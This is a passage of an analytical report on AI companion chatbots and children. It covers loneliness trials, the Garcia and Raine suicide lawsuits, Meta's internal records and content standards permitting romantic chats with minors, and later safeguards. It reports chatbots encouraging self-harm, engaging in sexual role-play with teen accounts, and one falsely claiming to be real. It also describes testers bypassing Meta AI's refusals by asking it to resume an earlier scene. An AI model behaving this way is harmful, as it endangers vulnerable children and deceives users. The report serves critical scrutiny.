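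Use in the trial was also very light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Active users of Character.AI reportedly averaged at least 80 minutes a day. The trial may therefore miss effects that appear only in children who chat for hours.

Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that AI can take the place of human contact, although most of their 625 participants used it mainly for practical work. Loneliness fell slightly when participants gave up AI (a coefficient of −0.10), and the effect was still there two weeks after they started using it again. Participants said they had asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to the chatbot. Because they knew they were giving up AI, they may have made a special effort to see people. If the effect is real, a chatbot can reduce contact with friends even if it doesn't act like one,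 for example when a teenager asks ChatGPT to explain the chemistry homework instead of calling a classmate.

None of these trials focused on children. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that findings from adults don't automatically apply to adolescents, but considers it plausible that very human-like chatbots affect adolescents more. Teenagers care a great deal about what others think of them and are still learning to manage their feelings. But they may recover from a bad habit faster than a 40-year-old who has few occasions to meet new people. The adult trials can't show which of these differences matters more.

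### What children may gain

The relief people feel after talking to a companion is probably real. Moen reports that in experiments, a short session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. For a child who can't sleep because of an argument at school, feeling better for an hour helps, even if it makes no difference by the end of the month.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers' relationships with companions and their possible overreliance on them. It describes companions as a place where teenagers can disclose problems, explore their identity and rehearse difficult social situations. For example, a shy 14-year-old might try out three ways of asking someone to join her at lunch, and a boy who thinks he may be gay can say so for the first time without his classmates finding out. Reddit posts don't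 show whether this practice helps teenagers when they talk to other people, and a chatbot that always agrees may prepare them poorly for rejection.

The case for companions is strongest for children who have nobody else to turn to. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly one in five adolescents use general AI tools for emotional support or mental health advice. Some of them could talk to a parent, but others need help with a problem involving the parent they live with. Many families can't pay for a therapist, and school counsellors aren't available at night. De Freitas's working paper cites a study in which 90% of students who used a chatbot for support were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. The paper suggests that a companion may provide vital support for students in acute distress.

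There is better evidence for chatbots built for therapy. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* cites a 2023 analysis of many studies, which suggests that conversational agents can reduce depression and distress in some settings, although the studies were short and paid little attention to safety. Nagata and colleagues point out that therapeutic tools usually work within tight limits and under clinical supervision. A character on a social app that introduces itself as a therapist has neither. Still, the success of therapeutic tools shows that the technology can help, so children's options needn't be limited to an app like Character.AI or no chatbot at all.

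Children who have nobody else to talk to have the most to gain from AI companions, but a chatbot's mistake is also most dangerous for them. A teenager with caring parents and close friends has other people who might notice that something is wrong. If a child without that support tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the child's safety may depend on whether it responds properly. Meta's chatbot did so in about one in five test conversations.

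### The Garcia case

Families have brought the most serious allegations to court. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, as well as its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14.

Much of the public record comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether the case could go ahead. At that stage, a judge has to treat the complaint's allegations as true, so the account below is Garcia's, and no court has decided whether it is correct.

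Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women's interest. Another presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months, he had become withdrawn and left the school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. He also began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version.

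His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know he was using Character.AI and thought social media was the cause. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and wrote to the character, which asked him to "come home". He died shortly afterwards.

Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the central allegation, that the company behind Character.AI programmed its chatbots to pass as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover". The company mainly argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech and that Character.AI is not a product under product liability law. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. In these arguments, the companies did not address whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's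 death, which would have been a question for a trial.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability continue, rejecting the free-speech defence for now. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress because she did not consider the alleged conduct outrageous enough to meet the legal standard, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

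In January 2026, all the remaining defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case before trial, along with four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy reported at the time, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the terms were not public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the court filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case. A settlement is weak evidence of who was right, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

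### Other families' cases

Another case against Character.AI concerned a 17-year-old in Texas. His family alleged that a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI after his suicide in 2025. Torney says that Adam first used ChatGPT for his education and later confided in it, and that it continued to discuss suicide with him instead of directing him elsewhere. His family claims that it acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for his death.

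In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). The words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against the company the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

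Chat records make these lawsuits unusually informative because they contain the exact words and time of each message, while surveys rely on what teenagers remember. If the records are accurate, some chatbots sent vulnerable children messages that no responsible adult would send.

The records don't show whether a child would have lived if they hadn't used the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a child who is already in danger may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. JURIST cites OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it in a given week. Among so many people, some would die by suicide whatever the chatbot said. Others may be alive because it persuaded them to call someone, but these cases are unlikely to appear in lawsuits because the families have no reason to sue.

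This matters for how courts assign blame. Garcia asked for strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm its product caused even if it had not been careless. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, objects that strict liability compensates visible harm and may discourage companies from developing systems whose benefits are harder to see. His objection is a fair warning about using lawsuits to judge whether chatbots do more good than harm overall. But it is less persuasive as a defence of a particular design, because a company could stop a character from telling a 14-year-old to be faithful to it and still keep most of the benefits.

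### Separating the business model from the chatbot

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of the business model. To do so, researchers would have to compare how similar people fare with two versions of a companion, only one of them optimised for engagement.

A more engaging chatbot is not always worse for its users. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people given a chatbot with an expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for a neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Yet among people who chatted for equally long, those with the expressive voice were less dependent on the chatbot and slightly less lonely than the text group.

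However, comparing people who chatted for equally long misses any harm an engaging voice does by making people chat longer. Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice faded with longer daily use. They made the voice expressive by giving ChatGPT written instructions. They did not train it to keep people talking, as Chai did, or test a streak or a paywall.

Chai and Meta have used A/B tests to compare companions trained in different ways, but they have published nothing about loneliness, sleep or friendships. The university researchers who measured loneliness couldn't make this comparison because they didn't have a commercial companion that they could train in two ways.

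Comparing existing apps doesn't isolate the effect of the business model either. Users of Flourish, the wellbeing app that let people leave without manipulation, might be happier than users of PolyBuzz for other reasons. People who choose a wellbeing app probably differ from those who choose an app with fictional boyfriends, and the two apps differ in much more than how they make money.

Advertising alone doesn't explain the families' cases. Character.AI only began showing ads more than a year after Sewell Setzer died, and Adam Raine used a paid version of ChatGPT. A company can profit from users' attachment without ads, but a poorly tested chatbot could cause the same harm.

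A company could run the missing study without making anyone's companion worse. It could keep half of the participating teenagers on the current version, give the other half a version without teasers, streaks or training for longer chats, and compare the two groups using the wellbeing surveys described earlier. It would need consent from the teenagers and their parents, safeguards for anyone in crisis, and outside researchers to run the surveys over several months. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 teenagers in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

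## What Meta's internal records show about companions for minors

When studies of users can't isolate the effect of the business model, a company's internal records can still show what managers knew and what reasons they gave. Many of Meta's records are now public, largely because of a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed in December 2023 and has since won.

The suit was originally about Meta's social apps. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Meta argued chatbots were irrelevant to the case and that it couldn't feasibly hand over the records four months before the trial. Torrez won this dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025. Some of the messages became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial began.

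The messages are company documents, but the state's lawyers chose which passages to quote in support of their case. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote none of the documents cited, so the evidence about his views is other people's accounts of what he said or decided.

### How Meta loosened its limits

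The only evidence for the earliest decision, in 2023, is what unnamed people told reporters. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Meta began with strict limits on racy conversation. Then contestants at Defcon, a hacker conference, tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. This was much harder to do with Meta's chatbot than with its rivals', but Meta's was also duller.

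Product managers told staff afterwards that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta relaxed its limits and made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Staff warned that this would let adults talk to sexualised characters posing as minors, and let minors have sexual conversations with chatbots. The company went ahead anyway, according to the same people.

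### The messages of early 2024

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to create and market romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating such characters because "it sexualizes minors".

In their quoted messages, Sinha and Davis discussed adults talking to characters portrayed as children, but not whether a real child may have a romantic conversation with a character of any age.

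In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is blacked out in the filing relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from having romantic conversations with characters under 18 and to block "explicit" conversations for "at least younger teens".

The summary of a 20 February meeting, by contrast, records that Zuckerberg wanted Meta to frame its approach around "choice and non-censorship", be less restrictive than staff had proposed, and let adults have racier conversations about sex. Only the last point is expressly about adults.

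In March, two employees exchanged messages about parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The employees also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be able to use.

This is second-hand evidence about Zuckerberg, since an employee was reporting what managers had said about his decision, and managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. It is much better evidence that staff had asked for an off switch by March 2024. Meta announced new parental controls for AI characters about 19 months later, in October 2025. It told Engadget (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*) that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. When it made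 that statement, Meta had just paused teenagers' access to the characters until the controls were ready.

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. In an email that Reuters quotes without a date, he worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and he predicted a public backlash.

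Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He argued that even the documents it selected show Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit AIs away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. The February message supports him on both points.

Stone's account and the March message about romance chatbots can both be accurate, because a ban on explicit conversations doesn't rule out romantic ones, and "at least younger teens" leaves open what 16- and 17-year-olds could do.

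Zuckerberg's testimony doesn't settle the matter, because the state's lawyers are unlikely to have questioned him about these messages. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial* reports that jurors watched a deposition he recorded in March 2025, eight months before Torrez won access to the chatbot records.

### Late concessions for teenagers

The argument inside Meta continued through 2024. The Wall Street Journal reports that Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companionship chatbots to older teenagers. Late in the year, after more senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from user-created chatbots. The newspaper cites documents from the time as well as employees for this decision, so it is better supported than the story about Defcon. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted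 adding safeguards.

The concession did not cover Meta AI, which could also engage in sexual role-play and remained open to everyone aged 13 and over. Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and didn't mention companionship or romance, so parents who relied on it would have had little reason to ask for a way to turn the tools off.

### What the content standards allowed

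Meta also had a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained its chatbots. A mistake in such a document can matter more than one in a policy statement, because people who judge replies during training may teach the chatbot to repeat it.

Reuters obtained the standards and described them in August 2025, in a report that Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The most widely quoted passage allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The standards also allowed a chatbot to describe a child as attractive, and one example of an acceptable reply praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. They prohibited descriptions that presented children under 13 as sexually desirable.

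A second article published the same day, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), adds that the standards' examples of acceptable role-play with minors included kissing and other physical intimacy. The standards thus distinguished romance from explicit sex, much as the messages from early 2024 did.

The example of the eight-year-old is strange, because Meta doesn't allow children under 13 on its apps. US Senator Markey of Massachusetts made a similar objection in a letter to the company. Whoever wrote the example presumably expected some younger children to use the apps anyway.

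According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. This shows the standards were official, but not that everyone who approved them had read each example. Under the standards, acceptable replies weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Stone confirmed the document was genuine. He said Meta had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. He called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Another representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals rather than policy.

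Several consistent examples and a separate limit for children under 13 are harder to explain as a mistake than a single bad sentence in a 200-page document would be. If Meta's real policy did ban these conversations, the contractors who followed the standards were applying the wrong rule, and the ban would not have protected children.

Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to give Reuters the revised document. The version Horwitz described also had no rule against chatbots claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting. He reports the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old whose mind had declined after a stroke. A Meta character called "Big sis Billie" assured him that she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. A child might also believe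 a chatbot that claims to be real.

### Meta's own tests

Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified for the state in February 2026 and cited Meta's tests of its own technology. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that the chatbots violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, though other results may have been considerably better.

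Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) describes the product as unreleased, although the university's title suggests that children could use these chatbots. The 67% therefore can't be a failure rate for conversations that children had on Instagram. If Meta held the product back because of the results, its testing worked as it should.

Such tests usually rely on red-teaming, so the rate wouldn't apply to ordinary use of a released chatbot either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot fails on 67% of provocative prompts and that one in 10,000 ordinary conversations includes such a prompt. The chatbot would then fail in about one conversation in 15,000, which would still mean about 670 failures a day if it had ten million conversations daily.

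The evidence about the version teenagers could use is more direct. In an internal note quoted by The Wall Street Journal, an employee described tests in which the AI broke its rules within a few prompts, even after the tester claimed to be 13. The note doesn't include a failure rate. In the newspaper's own tests, which began in January 2025 and grew to hundreds of conversations, Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused at first, but the testers could regularly get past a refusal by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

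Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative. It then gave teenagers' accounts a separate version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing. This change again limited explicit content more than romance.

In May 2026, the court also heard from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations and about the dangers to minors. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge relied on this testimony in one finding, which treats such conversations as a form of harmful engagement. In that finding, the judge didn't cite the 2024 messages or decide why Meta allowed romantic role-play.

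### Was engagement the motive?

Five days after the Reuters articles appeared, a group of senators connected the standards to Meta's business in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2025). They wrote that the company had strong financial incentives to maximise the time people spend with its chatbots, including by having one pose as a child's girlfriend. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they relied on press reports and had no new records.

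Current and former employees who worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the decision, reports that Meta loosened the limits to make its chatbots as engaging as possible. These people were well placed to know, but neither article names them, and the two may share some sources.

Alison Lee, who used to work in Meta's Responsible AI division, did speak under her own name. She told Horwitz that the best way to sustain use is to exploit people's desire to feel seen and affirmed. But Lee left Meta before the division closed in late 2023 and was describing the incentives of the whole industry, so her account isn't evidence of what managers discussed in 2024.

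The internal Meta documents that the First Judicial District Court quotes on time spent concern the company's social apps. A May 2020 presentation includes a diagram in which fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. It also warns that teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward makes them very vulnerable. Another presentation, from June 2023, describes the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

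Zuckerberg testified that time spent was an old goal and that Meta had focused on other measures since about 2017, according to Fortune (2026). But the judge found that Meta optimises its recommendation algorithms for engagement and time spent.

The clearest statements of an engagement goal for the chatbots are in Meta's paper on its character models and the contractor guidelines for unprompted messages, both of which are about training.

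| Record | Kind of evidence | Reason or aim in the published passages |
|---|---|---|
| Objections by Sinha and Davis, January 2024 | Messages in the state's filing | Protecting minors |
| Meeting of 20 February 2024 | Summary in the state's filing | Choice and non-censorship |
| Parental controls, March 2024 | Messages in the state's filing | A decision by Zuckerberg, with no reason |
| Clegg's warning | Email in the state's filing | Reputation and public backlash |
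| Content standards | Document that Reuters obtained | None for the rules on minors |
| Zuckerberg's complaints to managers | Accounts from unnamed employees | Dull chatbots, slow progress and missed opportunities |
| Paper on character models | Research that Meta published | More frequent and heavier use |
| Guidelines for unprompted messages | Contractor's document | Re-engagement and retention |
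| Instagram presentations, 2020 and 2023 | Trial exhibits | Time spent and engagement, but not with chatbots |

None of these documents gives engagement as a reason for allowing minors to have romantic conversations. The nearest thing to an explicit trade-off is The Wall Street Journal's report that the leaders of the AI product group were comfortable with the balance they had struck between "usage and propriety", a phrase the newspaper doesn't attribute to a document.

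Meta also couldn't have earned much from these conversations at the time. The newspaper described the chatbots as not yet hugely popular in April 2025, and Meta didn't start using AI chats to choose ads until that December. The newspaper also linked Meta's original limits on the chatbots to an "advertiser-friendly business model". Concern for advertisers therefore gave Meta a reason to keep the limits, even as it hoped to build a popular product by loosening them.

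### Competition, belief and haste

Competition was part of Meta's motive. The complaint after Defcon came from a comparison with other companies' chatbots, and Zuckerberg reportedly told staff in the autumn of 2024, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this". This motive is hard to separate from engagement, because social apps compete for people's time. But Meta was the only big company to allow romantic role-play, so it wasn't copying OpenAI or Google. The rivals that went further were start-ups selling sexual companions.

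Zuckerberg may also have sincerely believed in fewer restrictions. The summary from 20 February is the only document from the time that gives a reason for his position, and it cites choice. He used similar language in his deposition when asked why he had lifted a temporary ban on Instagram filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. Fortune reports that he said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves". He added that the examples people gave him had not convinced him that the filters would be harmful.

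The summary may not show what Zuckerberg believed, because it records how he wanted Meta to frame its "narrative", which could reflect either a principle or a public relations plan. Refusing parental controls is also hard to reconcile with a belief in choice, since an off switch would have given parents a choice they didn't have.

Haste explains the missing parental controls better than it explains the written permission for romantic conversations with children. Horwitz reports that Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for rolling out companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. He also wanted chatbots to draw on users' profiles, send the first message and make video calls, according to The Wall Street Journal. A team under that pressure might well put off building parental controls and enforce its rules unevenly. It is less likely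 to have written that permission by accident and then got several departments to approve it.

These motives can easily coexist, because a manager who fears losing to a livelier product will want a more engaging chatbot soon and may also dislike restrictions. The records are consistent with Meta wanting people to take up companions quickly and treating some safety limits as obstacles. They are much weaker evidence that Meta allowed romance for minors specifically to keep them chatting. Its product staff had even tried to steer users towards holiday plans, sport and history homework, but companionship remained the main use.

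Earlier drafts of the standards might reveal more about the motive. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), a US senator demanded every draft, including tracked changes, and asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. A draft showing who added the sentence about romantic conversations, with a comment explaining why, would be better evidence than any of the 2024 messages.

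## What the companies have changed on their own

In March 2024, the managers of Meta's AI group opposed letting parents turn off its chatbots. Less than two years later, the company cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters. Character.AI and OpenAI have also restricted what minors can do, mostly since the lawsuits and press reports of 2024 and 2025.

A company gives up far more with some of these changes than with others. If it bars minors from a chatbot, it loses all the time they would have spent on it, while if it alerts a parent, it loses almost nothing. It also matters whether a measure is on by default. When Instagram introduced a reminder to take a break, very few teenagers used it, according to Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *You only get like two hours of alcohol*. Meta has since turned it on by default for teenagers.

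### Taking companions away from minors

Character.AI made the largest change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat, in which users can write anything to a character, for under-18s by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported for *Fortune*. Until then it limited them to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then gradually less, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says the chats ended on 25 November.

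After losing access to Character.AI's chatbots, minors could still generate images and reread old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. In a lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that minors can also use Stories, a feature for interactive fiction with the same characters.

About a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts were registered to minors, so the ban risked losing the company roughly that share of its users, and a larger share of its chatting time if teenagers used the app more than adults did. Dataconomy's *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users* (2025) reports that use by under-18s had already fallen noticeably before the ban, after the company restricted romantic conversations and began telling people how long they had spent on the app.

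In October 2025, Meta promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would soon be able to block some or all of its AI characters. On 23 January 2026, before those controls had arrived, Meta announced it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. A spokesperson said the company didn't want to build the parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*.

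According to Meta's announcement, the pause was still in effect in July 2026, and no news of the characters' return had appeared by early December. The pause protects more children than the promised controls would have, because it doesn't depend on a parent finding a setting. If Meta brings the characters back on the terms it announced in October 2025, teenagers will have access again unless a parent turns it off.

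Meta probably lost less from its pause than Character.AI lost from its ban. By October 2025, teenagers could use only a limited group of Meta's characters, on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. The pause also left them with Meta AI, the general assistant, which a fifth of American teenagers were already using. A teenager can still talk to the assistant about a lonely weekend. *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) points out that the October plan gave parents no way to turn the assistant off.

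Meta has limited at least one newer product to adults from the start. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse, released in September, is for people aged 18 and over.

### How age prediction works

How well a ban on minors works depends on how accurately the company can identify them. To predict ages, a company can train a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, so that the model learns which habits go with which age. The model then estimates the probability that each of the other accounts belongs to someone under 18. If the probability is above a chosen cut-off, the company treats the user as a minor.

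To estimate users' ages, Character.AI planned to look at their conversations, other activity and any connected social media accounts, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. EMARKETER adds that the company also considered which characters they chose. These signals are hard to interpret on a role-play app, where users may play characters much older or younger than themselves. OpenAI began predicting ages in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as how old an account is and what time of day its owner is active.

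Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app has a million users and 100,000 of them are under 18. With a low cut-off, the model catches 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. The app then treats 10,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, so a third of the people it restricts are adults. With a higher cut-off, the model catches 70% of the minors and flags 1% of the adults. This reduces the number of adults who lose access by mistake to 9,000 but raises the number of minors who keep it to 30,000.

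An adult whom the model flags as a minor can usually appeal. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reports that Character.AI's fallback was facial recognition or a government identity document. Some adults will reasonably refuse to give either to a company that stores their private conversations. A minor whom the model mistakes for an adult has no reason to appeal and keeps access to the adult characters. On Meta's apps, that minor also doesn't get the default protections for teenagers.

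Mistaking an adult for a minor costs a company more than mistaking a minor for an adult. Adults who lose access complain or cancel their subscriptions, while a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult looks like another satisfied customer. A company that considers only revenue will therefore require strong evidence before it treats a user as a minor. OpenAI has said it will do the opposite and use the under-18 version when it is unsure of a user's age.

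Outsiders can rarely check such promises. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*, which discusses a report on children's online safety, describes age assurance as widespread but inconsistent and largely unaudited. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company had lacked goals or metrics for finding users under 13. Meta has since accepted error limits in its settlement with the states.

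### Limits on what the chatbot may say

Since October 2025, Meta has used a default setting meant to give teenagers only AI replies that would be suitable in a film for ages 13 and over. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company trains Meta AI not to have romantic or sexual conversations with teenagers, which its content standards had allowed until August 2025. Parents can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, which makes the assistant decline more requests.

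Film ratings are an odd model for a chatbot, because a film doesn't give its viewers personal advice. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* describes a test in which an account posing as a teenager said that a flower looked delicious and asked whether to eat it. Meta AI agreed, in an exchange that would be acceptable in a film for 13-year-olds.

The ban on romance matters more for engagement, since Nick Clegg had worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of Meta's companions. If he was right, Meta has given up valuable engagement. Meta has not said in its announcements how often the assistant still breaks the rule.

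xAI has a Kids Mode for Grok, but a parent has to turn it on. Common Sense Media's testers found in early 2026 that Grok still produced sexually violent language in this mode, and that the mode existed only in the mobile app. A child could get around it by opening Grok's website.

### What parents can see

In April 2026, Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI assistant. A parent who supervises a teenager's account can see topics from the last seven days, such as "School" or "Health and Wellbeing", and tap one to see narrower categories such as fitness or mental health. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that a topic appears even if the assistant refused to answer. The list has at most ten topics, and teenagers can see it too, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about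 what their teens ask*.

Hutchinson reported that Meta added the same list to the separate Meta AI app in October 2026, again without showing the conversations. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the rollout as global.

Hiding the conversations from parents is defensible, because a girl who is working out whether she is gay may have good reasons to keep her father from reading her questions. But a list of topics is a poor way to spot dependence. "Mental health" could mean one question for a school essay or two hours of crying every night, and a parent can't tell which. Parents could judge the habit better from a count of late-night conversations, which would also disclose less of what the teenager said.

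In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents when a teenager shows signs of thinking about suicide or self-harm in an AI chat. An AI system flags these chats, and a person reviews each one before Meta alerts the parent. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta sends the alert anyway. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to extend them to the rest of the world by the end of the year. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about AI chats, as it already does for posts. It made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

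A quick alert could save a life, but it reaches only parents who already use supervision, and children whose parents pay less attention may need it most. For a few children, the parent is the cause of their distress. Others may stop confiding in the assistant once they know a parent could hear about it. That is good if they talk to a person instead, but they may end up talking to nobody.

Meta says that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give the starting number. The share of teenagers could have risen from 2% to 5%, or from 20% to 45%. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) finds that Snap's risk assessment under European Union rules also doesn't disclose how many teenagers or parents use Family Center, the company's main parental tool.

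Snap was early to offer a parental control for its chatbot. Since January 2024, parents have been able to use Family Center to stop My AI from replying to their teenager.

OpenAI followed with parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, disable some features and receive a notice if the system detects "acute distress", according to AP News' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* (2025). A teenager can avoid these controls by using an account their parents don't know about.

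All of these tools depend on parents to act. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, criticized this approach in Fortune (2026) when discussing Meta's alerts for worrying Instagram searches, which came before the chatbot alerts. He argued that a company shouldn't market a product to teenagers if it is unsafe without a parent's intervention. He is right that a safeguard shouldn't depend on how much free time a child's parents have. Still, some risks are hard to remove from the product, and a parent who learns that their child is having suicidal thoughts can do things that no chatbot can.

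### Breaks and time limits

Meta lets parents limit a teenager's total time in an app, including time spent talking to AI, to as little as 15 minutes a day. This limit could reduce engagement more than any other tool for parents, but it is off until a parent sets it. ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025, but these reminders are less restrictive because the user can continue with a tap.

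Teenagers can also swipe away the break reminder on Instagram. Making the reminder a default therefore raised the number of teenagers who see it, but not necessarily the number who stop. A break is probably even easier to refuse in a chat than in a feed, because the character may have just asked the teenager a question.

### Changing how the model treats attachment

Besides blocking topics, OpenAI has tried to change how ChatGPT responds to users who rely on it emotionally. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users* describes a late 2025 update meant to help people in psychological distress. OpenAI also trained the model to encourage contact with other people. For example, if a user says they would rather talk to ChatGPT than to people, it should welcome the conversation but add that it can't replace the people in their life.

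OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users. It also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, using an automated system to score them against its own rules. The updated GPT-5 was scored as behaving properly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Although OpenAI ran these tests itself, the size of the improvement suggests that a company can train a chatbot to discourage dependence if it decides to.

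This kind of change may reduce engagement considerably. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI nevertheless added principles for teenagers to its published rules in December 2025. Under these principles, the model should avoid immersive romantic role-play with teenagers.

Meta has promised less. In its announcements from October 2025 to July 2026, it does not say how its chatbots should respond when a user says goodbye, or whether they may message a teenager unprompted. It does say that more than 75 clinicians reviewed Meta AI's replies to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. As a result, Meta wants the assistant to acknowledge a teenager's feelings when it suggests a helpline, and not to end the conversation too abruptly. This is sensible in a crisis, although a longer conversation would also score higher on an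 engagement measure.

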